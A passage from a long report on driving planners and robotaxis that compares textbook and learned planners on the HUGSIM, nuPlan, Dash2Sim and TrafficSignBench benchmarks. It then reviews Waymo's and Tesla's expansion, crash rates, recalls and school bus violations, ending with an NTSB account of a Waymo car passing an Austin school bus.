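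Closed-loop simulators also have faults. In nuPlan, the other cars either replay their recorded motion without reacting to the car under test, or follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) and drive too passively. When Dauner and colleagues replayed the human driver's path, it scored 94 with replayed traffic and 80 with reactive traffic.

Because nuPlan supplies perfect perception, Look needed a simulator that produces camera images. *HUGSIM* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024) builds one from recorded drives. It uses Gaussian splatting, which represents a street as many soft-edged coloured blobs in three dimensions. Software can then render camera views from places the recording car never went. The model receives these images and returns waypoints, a controller turns the waypoints into steering and acceleration, and the simulator moves the car and renders the next images. HUGSIM also adds cars,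 some of which steer at the vehicle under test.

Its HD-Score multiplies the share of the route completed by the average score per step for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, keeping a safe time to collision, and comfort. Look reports the result on a scale from 0 to 100, so a car that completes half the route with an average of 0.8 scores 40. A run ends at the first collision, so a car that crashes early loses most of the points.

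### The sixteen textbook planners

Look's planners split the job in two. One method decides where to drive, and another decides how fast to go along that path and how far to depart from it. He implemented four of each, which gives sixteen combinations. They read UniAD's detected objects, forecasts and road masks, the car's own motion, and a navigation command (left, right or straight). They have no detailed map, and they send six waypoints to the same controller as before. The best combination, hybrid A\* followed by trajectory optimisation, works as follows:

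1. The planner draws a fan of curves ahead of the car. Among those that turn as the navigation command asks, it keeps the one that stays longest on the road that UniAD has detected. It sets a goal on this curve, just beyond what the car can reach in three seconds.
2. It marks stationary objects as obstacles on a grid. It leaves moving cars to step 4, along with any stopped car directly ahead in the same lane, which may only be waiting in traffic.
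3. Hybrid A\* searches for a path to the goal. Ordinary A\* keeps extending the partial path with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated cost to the goal. But it moves from cell to cell and can produce corners that no car could take. Hybrid A\* uses short arcs within the car's turning limits, and checks the car's whole outline against the obstacles.
4. An optimiser chooses the steering and acceleration for the next three seconds. It compares the car's planned position at each moment with where UniAD expects every other road user to be at that moment.

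The optimiser treats the car as a bicycle, with one front wheel and one rear wheel. For a car at position (*X*, *Y*) with heading θ, speed *v*, wheelbase *L*, steering angle φ and acceleration α, the standard equations are

d*X*/d*t* = *v* cos θ, d*Y*/d*t* = *v* sin θ, dθ/d*t* = (*v*/*L*) tan φ, d*v*/d*t* = α.

At 5 m/s, a steering angle of 10° turns a car with a 2.8 m wheelbase by about 18° per second. The optimiser minimises the total cost Σ*J*ₖ subject to these equations. The cost *J*ₖ at step *k* adds up terms for discomfort, unsuitable speed, distance from the path, closeness to other road users, and leaving the road. The problem can have several good solutions, because a car can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, while the paths in between hit it. The optimiser therefore starts from several guesses (the path itself, copies shifted to either side, and a braking manoeuvre) and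 returns the lowest-cost result that avoids a collision.

Look specified an objective and the physics, and the program finds its behaviour by search, with no rule telling the car to pass a parked car on the left. In principle, raising only the weight on comfort would give a gentler ride, which would be transfer to a new objective without retraining, though Look did not test this. He did use data to set the weights, running a random search on 120 nuScenes training scenes for plans that stayed close to the human's and rarely collided. He then used the same settings on HUGSIM.

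### What the swap changed

UniAD's own planner had an HD-Score of 32.0, and the best textbook planner raised it to 41.8. In one scenario a car stands still 20 m ahead. The learned planner keeps driving and hits it after four seconds, for a score of 1. The textbook planner passes it on the left and scores 99. The gain depended heavily on what the inserted car was doing (the table uses plain averages over scenarios, so its figures differ slightly from the overall scores):

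| Inserted car | Gain (± standard error) | Best textbook planner | UniAD's planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | +18.8 ± 4.2 | 45.4 | 26.6 |
| Oncoming | +17.8 ± 4.1 | 30.3 | 12.5 |
| Crossing | +15.1 ± 8.0 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
| Same direction | +10.8 ± 3.4 | 54.9 | 44.0 |
| Several types | +9.8 ± 5.4 | 30.9 | 21.1 |
| None | +8.1 ± 3.0 | 67.4 | 59.3 |
| Steers at the vehicle | −1.0 ± 2.8 | 12.9 | 13.9 |

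The path search handles standing cars, and the check against forecasts handles oncoming ones. Neither helps against a car that steers at the vehicle, because UniAD's forecasts miss the turn and so the optimiser avoids the wrong place. In the textbook planner's largest losses, UniAD's faster planner had already gone past when the other car arrived, and the slower textbook planner had not. The textbook planner also left the route more often at turns, because UniAD's road masks often miss the branch that the route takes.

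One second after a start at 1 m/s, the textbook planner was doing 2.2 m/s and the learned one 3.5 m/s. But slower driving does not seem to explain the whole result, because the gain was 14.6 points in the 110 scenarios where the two drove at nearly the same speed and only 4.0 points in the 133 where the textbook planner was much slower over the first four seconds.

In 31 of the 182 runs in which the learned planner hit a car, the textbook planner completed the route. Look attributes these crashes to the learned planner. In another 131 runs, both planners hit a car, and he cannot tell which part of the system was at fault. Attributing the 31 crashes to the learned planner is reasonable but not certain, because once the two planners steer differently, UniAD receives different camera images, and in some runs the textbook planner may have gained a clearer view of the obstacle. Running both planners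 on the simulator's true object positions would help to settle this, and Look lists it as future work.

The 41.8 is also the best of sixteen scores. The sixteen textbook planners averaged 33.5, only 1.5 points above UniAD's planner. Choosing the planner with the best nuScenes and nuPlan results, which samples smooth curves around a reference line, would have given 34.9 on HUGSIM, a gain within two standard errors. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the top score, since the gain was about seven standard errors and another path search with the same optimiser gained 9.0 points. However, HUGSIM gives inflated scores to planners that search for their own path, because it ignores the driving direction and does not penalise using the oncoming lane. nuPlan does penalise this, and the planner that scored 41.8 on HUGSIM scored a modest 81.6 on nuPlan's standard test.

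UniAD is also a 2023 design, and a model with a stronger learned planner might lose less, or nothing, in such a swap. WA-JEPA, a newer learned model, scored 44.9 on the same 436 scenarios. It did better than Look's best planner on the easy and medium scenarios but worse on the hard ones (30.6 against 34.8). WA-JEPA does not run on UniAD's perception, so its lead is weak evidence of better planning. Scores from other versions of the simulator, such as DriveZero's 42.6, are even harder to compare, since UniAD's own score varies from 25.7 to 34.5 between versions.

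### PDM-Closed and the benchmark's own metric

Rule-based planners had already beaten learned ones in 2023, though with perfect perception. IDM, the formula that did so well in the closed-loop tests of Dauner and colleagues, sets the acceleration to

α = α₀ [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)^δ − (*d*₀/*d*)²],

where α₀ is the acceleration limit, *v*₀ the target speed, *d* the gap to the car ahead, *d*₀ the safety margin, and δ an exponent, commonly 4. With α₀ = 1 m/s², a car at half its target speed and twice the safety margin accelerates at 1 − 0.06 − 0.25 = 0.69 m/s². If the gap shrinks to half the margin, the last term rises to 4 and the car brakes at about 3 m/s².

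Dauner and colleagues extended the formula into a planner called PDM-Closed. It runs IDM at five target speeds and three positions across the lane, which gives 15 proposals. It simulates each proposal for four seconds, assuming everyone else keeps their present speed and direction, then scores the results and takes the best. If the best proposal leads to a collision within two seconds, the planner brakes hard. PDM-Closed scored 92 to 93 in closed loop, compared with 72 to 73 for the best learned planner in their comparison.

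PDM-Closed chooses among its proposals with a scoring function that closely resembles nuPlan's own. *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the function, which multiplies penalties for collisions, leaving the road and failing to advance by a weighted sum for time to collision, speed, progress, direction and comfort. PDM-Closed therefore selects plans by nearly the same criteria it is tested on, while a network trained to imitate people does not. This accounts for some of its lead over learned planners but probably not all, since plain IDM scores no proposals and still beat the best learned planner by 3 to 5 points. Look's best nuPlan planner uses its own cost function and came within 2.8 points of PDM-Closed, although he had tuned its weights against the official score on 84 training scenarios. Learned planners have since nearly caught up on the standard test, where CaRL,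 which learns by reinforcement, scores 91.3 against 92.8 for PDM-Closed.

PDM-Closed does much worse when a scene requires something its designers left out, such as changing lanes. Hallgarten, Stoll and Zell tested it on blocked lanes, jaywalkers and other rare events in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024). It scored highest of the planners they tried, but only 42 per cent, and it did worse than plain IDM when pedestrians stepped into the road. RAD, the rule-based planner in *RAD-LAD*, scored 72 on the same test. It adds lane changes, searches for a new route at every step, and relaxes some penalties when the way is blocked. Much of PDM-Closed's weakness was therefore due to missing rules rather than a limit of rule-based planning, although someone had to notice the failures and write the rules. RAD also draws some of its proposals from clusters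 of recorded human drives.

Test14-hard, another nuPlan test, consists of scenarios that PDM-Closed handles badly, so a planner that beats it there has proved less than it seems. RAD scores 80.5 with reactive traffic and Look's best planner 79.3, against 75.2 for PDM-Closed. (Look's abstract gives PDM-Closed 76.1, but his results table and *RAD-LAD* agree on the lower figure.)

### Road works

Learned planners should have an advantage in unfamiliar places if their training gives them a general sense of traffic. Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dash2Sim* with road works, which are rare in planners' training recordings. They converted dashcam videos from 17 American cities into scenes for the nuPlan simulator and ran closed-loop tests on 2,201 of them. The planners had trained on nuPlan's ordinary driving and received the true positions of cones, barriers and traffic.

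With replayed traffic, PDM-Closed scored 53.0, while three purely learned planners, PlanTF, Diffusion Planner and Pluto, scored 17.7, 24.0 and 32.7. With reactive traffic, the smallest gap between PDM-Closed and a learned planner fell from 20 points to 13. PlanTF hardly moved forward, and Diffusion Planner collided in about half the scenes. The highest score, 57.5, came from a hybrid that adds a rule-based safety mechanism to Pluto, almost 25 points more than Pluto scored without it.

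No planner did well. Removing all the moving traffic raised PDM-Closed's score only to 56.4, so most of the difficulty lay in the layout of the road works. Drivers often have to follow cones into another lane or across a double yellow line, and the planners failed to make those lane changes. A rule to follow the centre of the lane helps on an ordinary street but is wrong in these situations.

More varied training data helped one learned planner but left it far behind the rule-based PDM-Closed. Ghosh and colleagues trained PlanTF on road-work scenes from a growing number of cities. Data from ten cities closed most of its gap with Diffusion Planner, which was trained without road works, and data from all 17 brought the two roughly level. But Diffusion Planner itself scored only 24.0. The experiment shows that situation transfer improves with the variety of places in the training data, but not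 that ten cities' worth would let a learned planner outperform a rule-based one.

Hybrid planners have done well in research since the 2023 nuPlan competition, in which all the top entries combined learned forecasts of the car's path with rule-based selection or correction. In Waymo's robotaxis, a validation layer also checks the learned planner's output. The learned part contributes more in some hybrids than in others. *RAD-LAD* combines RAD with LAD, a planner built on a small language model that can also explain its plan in text about ten times a second. The combination scored 74 on the test of rare events, only two points more than RAD alone.

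### Traffic signs

Traffic signs are the clearest case of driving knowledge that people have already written down. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) turns 34 signs into rules that a simulator can check and provides 5,800 test scenes in which the sign matters. In some, the shortest route to the destination runs down a street that the sign forbids. A planner passes only if it obeys the sign and reaches the destination.

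Standard planners passed between 2.9 and 9.0 per cent of the time. They included the hand-written IDM, whose variants ranked highest, and CaRL, which ranked last despite having scored 91.3 on nuPlan. The low scores are weak evidence about learning itself, because these planners had no explicit access to the rules. But the scores show that a planner can do well on progress and collisions while breaking the law, and that a hand-written planner applies only the rules programmed into it.

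Smirnova and colleagues then added explicit constraints, such as hard braking before a stop line, to the same planners without changing the underlying models. Pass rates rose to between 64.3 and 80.0 per cent, and CaRL went from last to first. Most of the remaining failures were crashes or missed destinations, since these planners obeyed the signs in at least 94 per cent of scenes.

A network can also learn to follow the rules by imitating planners constrained by them. PlanT-2, an imitation planner, had passed 5.9 per cent of scenes. Smirnova and colleagues trained a new version on the constrained planners' best drives, with each sign's identity as an added input, and it passed 72.3 per cent. It also handled obstacle signs better than any of the planners it learned from. When they hid the signs' identities in a paired test on 580 scenes, the pass rate fell from 72.8 to 15.4 per cent, so the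 network was using the signs rather than just driving more carefully.

Written sign rules also transfer well between countries. The benchmark uses Russian traffic law, and 91 per cent of its signs have an equivalent in Germany and 97 per cent in Britain. A developer who moves the system abroad can keep most of the rules and change what the signs look like. The benchmark doesn't test whether a system can recognise the new signs through a camera, because the planner is given the identity of each sign. PDM-Closed likewise receives the true position of every car, while Look's planners rely on UniAD to find the cars. In all three cases the rules cover only part of planning, and on a real road they would need a learned perception system to identify what is there.

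## Robotaxis in new cities

Waymo's robotaxis combine learned planning with explicit checks, and they drive on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat. By late 2026 they were carrying passengers in 15 American cities. According to CNA's *Waymo to launch autonomous ride-hailing in Madrid next year* (2026), the company completes more than 500,000 paid rides a week. No benchmark tests situation transfer on this scale. But the test is not well controlled, because Waymo prepares each city before it removes the human driver, and most of what outsiders know about the system comes from Waymo.

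### How Waymo builds its driver

Early driverless cars used many small modules for separate tasks, such as detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and recognising green lights. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), this system became impossible to maintain at scale, and the company now favours a few large models. It argues that, with enough capacity and data, these models can learn which features of a scene matter, which engineers previously had to guess. It also expects them to improve with more data and computing power, as language models have. Large "teacher" models train smaller "student" models, which use the car's computer more efficiently.

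The cars use cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses), and a detailed map. Autor compared Google's early car to a train on invisible tracks. Waymo now describes the map as one more input, a kind of memory that frees the onboard computer to deal with what is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. This matters for transfer because a car that treats its map as evidence can overrule it when the sensors disagree, instead of getting stuck where a road has been dug up.

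A separate validation layer in Waymo's cars checks every path the planner proposes against physical limits and traffic law. It is meant to block, for example, a left turn that would hit an oncoming car or run a red light. In the terms of the opening section, the layer is a constraint outside the learned policy, so the planner cannot override it to shorten a trip. Waymo considers the layer essential because a single network from pixels to steering gives engineers little insight into why it made a decision.

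Waymo describes the layer as an AI-based system that draws on reinforcement learning and on reasoning techniques from generative AI, so it is more than a short list of rules. It also depends on the car understanding its surroundings. A rule against driving in closed lanes has no effect if the system mistakes a closed lane for an open one.

### Practice in simulation

Waymo also objects to open-loop testing and relies on closed-loop simulation, in which a simulated driver who cuts across three lanes of a freeway will respond if the robotaxi brakes or swerves. It uses the same simulations to do reinforcement learning and to look for rare events before the cars encounter them on the road.

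In February 2026 the company announced a new source of such events, the Waymo World Model, which The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* describes. It starts from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned from a huge and varied collection of videos to generate scenes a user can move through. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar readings as well as camera images, so that the output matches what its cars would sense. Engineers can control a scene in three ways:

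- They can change what the robotaxi does, to see whether a different manoeuvre would have worked.
- They can change the road layout, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users.
- They can type a description, for example of a different time of day or different weather.

The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a scene as Waymo's sensors would record it. Waymo says that images made with Gaussian splatting, the technique behind HUGSIM, break up when the car strays too far from the recorded route, while its own generated scenes stay consistent. These scenes can also include things the fleet has never encountered; Waymo's examples include an elephant, a tornado and a flooded residential area. The Decoder notes that the announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluation. The main uncertainty is whether generated water or a generated elephant behaves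 enough like the real thing for practice in these scenes to be useful.

Waymo built an automated critic that searches its real drives and billions of simulated miles for undesirable behaviour. The critic checks for unsafe and illegal driving, jerky turns and uncomfortable braking, so that engineers can concentrate on the hardest cases. Waymo made it a separate system so that the driving system would not evaluate its own driving. The separation helps only to the extent that the two systems make different mistakes.

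### Tesla and Wayve

Tesla went further in replacing code with learning. Version 12 of the software it sells as Full Self-Driving reached customers in early 2024. According to the release notes, a single end-to-end network for city streets, trained on millions of video clips, replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ code. The line count gives an idea of how much driving behaviour Tesla's engineers had written by hand, but it isn't evidence that the network drives better. Tesla's cars rely on cameras and have neither lidar nor detailed city maps like Waymo's.

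In principle, a car that needs no detailed map can drive wherever its cameras can see, and Tesla's customers use its software all over the United States, though they have to supervise it. Tesla's driverless service operates only in Texas and Florida. It began in Austin in mid-2025 and reached San Antonio on 9 November 2026, according to KEDT's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). The number of autonomous vehicles Tesla had registered in Texas grew from 42 in May to more than 1,500 in November.

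Tesla's website claims that its driverless taxis have caused no injuries, but nobody can tell how impressive that is without knowing how many miles they have driven. At the human rate that Waymo uses for comparison, 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, drivers would have about 0.4 injury crashes in 100,000 miles and 377 in 100 million. American regulators require companies to report crashes but not miles driven, and Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) notes that most companies do not publish their mileage.

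Wayve, a London company that also builds end-to-end models and does not use detailed maps, has published something closer to a measure of transfer. In 2025 it reported that a model developed on British roads had needed about 500 hours of American driving, collected over eight weeks, to reach a similar standard in the United States. This figure usefully separates the local training from the original training, but the assessment is the company's own and was made with safety drivers aboard. At an average of 25 mph, 500 hours is 12,500 miles. At the human rate above, a driver would have about a one-in-twenty chance of an injury crash over that distance. Data on this scale can show that ordinary driving carries over to a country with different rules and habits, but they contain too few rare events to show that the car is ready to drive without a safety driver. Wayve mainly supplies carmakers.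 Nissan said in 2025 that it would use Wayve's software for driver assistance from its 2027 financial year, and Uber announced plans for a driverless trial with Wayve in London.

The dispute over maps and sensors is partly about how to transfer driving skills to a new city. Waymo has to make and maintain a map of each city, a written description that gives the car some knowledge of the place on its first day there. Tesla and Wayve avoid that work and rely on the model to generalise. Waymo says its 200 million miles make it clear that driverless service at scale requires more than cameras. But its cars had cameras, lidar and radar throughout, so those miles show that the combination works without showing that cameras alone would have failed.

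### Fifteen cities, and what Waymo does before each

Waymo took five years to reach its first five cities and added ten more in 2026.

| First driverless rides for the public | Cities |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Phoenix |
| 2022 | San Francisco |
| 2024 | Los Angeles |
| 2025 | Austin, Atlanta |
| Early 2026 | Dallas, Houston, San Antonio |
| September 2026 | Denver, San Diego, Tampa |
| Other dates in 2026 | Miami, Orlando, Nashville, Las Vegas |

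Each launch follows much the same sequence. Waymo maps the area and drives its cars there with trained specialists behind the wheel. After a formal safety review, it removes the specialists and offers rides to its own employees, then to people on a waiting list, and finally to anyone with the app. According to Waymo's posts on Dallas and Houston, moving from the waiting list to general access took about six months, from February to August 2026. By then, nearly 150,000 people had ridden in Dallas. The launches in San Diego and Tampa went faster. Waymo announced in July that employee rides would soon begin in both cities. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported the first public riders on 2 September, and *From the road* (Waymo, 2026) announced access for everyone on 14 October.

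Freeways, airports and new vehicles usually come later, after separate testing. When Waymo began putting its system into the Hyundai IONIQ 5 in 2026, it brought back the specialists for that car. Testing also starts from the beginning in countries with different traffic. Waymo plans a driverless service in Madrid in 2027 and is starting there with specialists at the wheel.

The pace of expansion in 2026 suggests that much of the driving skill carries over from one city to the next. But Waymo also keeps using the critic's findings from the fleet's daily driving to improve its software. A later release may therefore have learned from driving in Dallas even if Waymo never trained a separate model for the city.

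A launch after local preparation reflects both transfer and adaptation. To separate them, Waymo would have to run a fixed version of its software in a city new to it, with a specialist aboard and no local map, and publish how often the specialist intervened. It would then repeat the test after the usual preparation. The first result would measure transfer, and the improvement in the second would measure adaptation. Waymo's headline safety figures cannot replace this experiment because they count only miles without a human driver, which excludes the supervised period when the system first encounters a city's peculiarities.

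The number of cities is also a poor measure of how widely the driving skill could transfer. Kara Kockelman, a civil engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told KEDT that Waymo and Tesla started in Austin because the state's rules were permissive and the city was friendly to new technology. They then expanded to other large Texas cities because those had many potential riders.

### Crash rates in five cities

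Waymo publishes crash rates for the five cities where it has driven longest, covering 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The table shows the number of crashes with any reported injury per million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
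| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction is 95 per cent, or about 3 crashes where the benchmark predicts 58.

The Waymo figures come from the crash reports that American law requires. The human benchmark comes from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, on the same types of road apart from freeways. Waymo's researchers weight the benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. They also raise the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes not reported to the police. This adjustment is the easiest to question, because the estimate is national and reporting habits vary from place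 to place, but it does not account for the whole advantage. Removing it would lower the overall benchmark from 3.77 to about 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68) and the reduction from 82 to 74 per cent. In Los Angeles, the least favourable city, the reduction would fall from 65 to about 49 per cent.

For judging transfer, Waymo's own rates are more informative than the percentages. They range only from 0.52 to 0.86, while the human rates differ by a factor of more than three. Atlanta has the second-highest Waymo rate but also the second-largest percentage reduction, because its human benchmark is so high. The system evidently drives about as safely in Austin and Atlanta as in the cities where it has most experience, although the Atlanta rate is based on only about seven injury crashes. The absence of serious crashes in Atlanta means little so far, because only about two would be expected at the benchmark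 rate, and a fleet with that average would have none about 15 per cent of the time.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, independently compared the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* says its researchers read the reports of 736 crashes of automated cars on public roads and judged 22 per cent serious enough for a human driver to have reported them to the police. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had covered about 50 million miles. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that IIHS found 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile overall for Waymo's cars than for human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024.

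Austin was the exception, where Waymo's cars had a higher crash rate than human drivers. Waymo had not yet opened to the public there in 2024, so this result probably rests on few miles and few crashes. Waymo's later figures for the city are among its best. The change might be due to adaptation after a poor start, to chance, or to the different kinds of crash the two studies count.

Both studies compare Waymo with all human drivers, including drunk and reckless ones. Domonoske (2026), in *Are robotaxis finally here?*, reports that many safety experts would prefer a comparison with professional drivers, or at least with well-behaved ones. Waymo replies that nobody publishes the mileage data such a comparison would need. The larger gap for this report is that Waymo's crash table includes none of the ten cities it added in 2026, so the figures cannot yet show how well the most recent and fastest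 transfers went.

### Floods, closed lanes and a police officer

In August, as Waymo was sending driverless cars to 15 American cities, The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) described a fleet that kept running into situations it was not prepared to handle. In San Francisco, cars shut down in a power outage and disrupted traffic during the Fourth of July fireworks, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems* quotes a Carnegie Mellon University expert who expects more such edge cases as the fleets grow.

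The number of incidents can grow because a fleet drives more, even if the skill transfers well. If a situation comes up once in 10 million miles, a fleet that drives a million miles a week will meet it every ten weeks, and one that drives five million will meet it every two, even if neither leaves Phoenix. The federal recall reports describe in some detail what happens after each failure, which is more informative than the number of incidents.

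Waymo's expansion to new places brought problems with flooding. These occurred in Texas and Georgia, whereas Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles account for 89 per cent of the miles in the company's crash data. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car slowed at a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road but drove on, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. KEDT reports that floodwater washed one of the company's cars off a road in San Antonio. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) gives Waymo's explanation that, on faster roads, a car might slow but not stop when it detected a lane that could be too flooded to cross. The cars could therefore detect flooding at least partly, and the fault lay in how they responded. Waymo had shown in February that its World Model could generate a flooded street, but that did not ensure that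 its cars would stop at one in April.

The first remedy was to tighten limits on the weather in which the cars could operate and to update their maps, according to NHTSA's letter on the recall. Both were explicit specifications that Waymo could apply to every car at once, without teaching the cars anything about water. They proved insufficient, and in May Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio because of extreme weather and cars entering flooded areas (SFist, 2026). By October the company said it had fixed the problem, and it opened San Antonio to all riders that month.

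Errors in freeway construction zones have been harder to fix, and they occurred in places Waymo knew well. The Washington Times (2026) reports that on six occasions in April, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones around Phoenix, the company's oldest market. On 18 May, seven cars drove between the cones of a lane closure in the San Francisco Bay Area. One couple's robotaxi sped through a construction zone with police in pursuit. The change that mattered in these cases was from city streets to freeways. The published crash comparison provides little evidence about that change because its human benchmark excludes freeways.

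In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gave two possible causes: the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, or they gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The first is a failure of perception, but the second looks more like the problem with finite penalties described in the opening section, where a system breaks a rule because something else in its objective outweighs the penalty. Every planner in the Dash2Sim tests also failed at road works, even when given the true position of each cone, so better perception alone may not be enough.

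Waymo paused freeway rides in May, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software. The failures came back in the autumn. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, cites a recall notice that lists at least eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo issued another update on 6 November, but within days three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways on 11 November, according to CBS News. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide. When it filed a further recall on 19 November, it was still working on the remedy and said the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

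Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of autonomous vehicles, complains in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning* that the public mostly has to take a company's word that it has fixed a problem. In this case regulators provided evidence that the June fix had not held. They are now asking whether another fix, a software update meant to stop the cars from passing school buses, has held.

The other recall of 19 November concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. *10 AI Lessons* uses an officer's hand signals at a collision site as an example of a scene that calls for a vision-language model, because the car has to interpret the signals in context. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the recall followed a crash in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked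 its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November. The car had apparently interpreted the signal correctly but had trouble determining how long the instruction applied once the officer was out of view.

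## The school bus rule

The rule for school buses can be stated in one sentence: when a bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out (a hinged stop sign on the driver's side), other drivers must stop and stay stopped. Every American state applies this to traffic in both directions on a two-lane road without a median, as Blad (2026) explains in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. By late January 2026, school districts in Austin and Atlanta had counted more than 30 violations by Waymo's driverless cars. In many of them, the car slowed or stopped but then drove on too soon.

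### From an Atlanta video to a recall

On 22 September 2025 an Atlanta school bus was letting children off when a Waymo car approached its right side from a side street. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, passed close to the children, and drove away along the bus's left side, past the stop arm. A local television station broadcast a video of the incident. NHTSA opened a federal inquiry on 17 October with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which describes the manoeuvre. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

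The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in the city between May and 11 November. In Austin, where school buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, the school district had counted 19 by 20 November. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that one of the Austin cars drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road.

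Waymo's engineers identified a cause in October, which the company later described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars are designed not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users intend. When a car was waiting for a school bus, the new software could wrongly determine that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would drive on to clear the road. On 30 October Waymo decided to correct this without waiting for its next regular release, and it updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. The updated software no longer prioritizes clearing the road over staying stopped for a school bus.

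Waymo told the Austin district on 5 November that the updates were in place, but the district counted five more violations by 20 November. Some of the cars involved may still have been running the old software. The district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. On 24 November the head of NHTSA's defects office e-mailed Waymo to ask whether it had a fix and intended to file a recall for it (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district published its videos on 1 December, after issuing its twentieth citation, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025).

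Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. It covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo said that the defect had caused no collisions and that its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers.

### Violations after the fix

| School district | Date of count | Violations by Waymo cars |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 20 November 2025 | 19 |
| Austin | 1 December 2025 | 20 |
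| Austin | Mid-January 2026 | 24 |
| Atlanta (since May 2025) | 11 November 2025 | 6 |
| Atlanta (since May 2025) | Late January 2026 | 9 |

FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* dates the last four Austin violations to 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, all well after the update. On 19 December, the car drove through an opposing lane as a child was about to cross to the bus. Blad gives a total of 23 violations for Austin.

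Waymo had tested its cars with the district's help earlier that month. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district lent a car park and seven buses of different makes, and Waymo brought two cars for four hours. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed. Four hours is a small sample, and a car park lacks the traffic around a real bus stop.

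Waymo's claim that its cars do better than human drivers is plausible but hard to check. FOX 7 Austin reports that the city has issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles of all kinds. Waymo's 24 are a tiny share of these, but its cars are also a tiny share of the traffic. A fair comparison would use each group's violations per encounter with a stopped school bus. Waymo says its cars safely handle thousands of these encounters a week nationwide, and NHTSA has asked it for the exact number.

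Austin's police compared Waymo with drivers who received a violation in the first semester, about 98 per cent of whom did not receive a second. The comparison is unfair if it treats Waymo's whole fleet as one driver, since a fleet has many more chances to offend again. But it is reasonable to ask why Waymo's violations recur, because the company responds to a violation by updating every car, and in Austin the violations continued after the update.

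### The bus on East Oltorf Street

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot issue penalties, opened its own inquiry in January 2026. Its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reconstructs one incident in detail.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, in clear weather and daylight, an Austin school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car was coming the other way.

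1. The Waymo car stopped. No other vehicle had done so yet.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car contacted remote assistance, a service in which a person elsewhere advises the car, and sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth car passed the bus, in the lane to the right of the Waymo car.
5. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
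6. The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it did the same.

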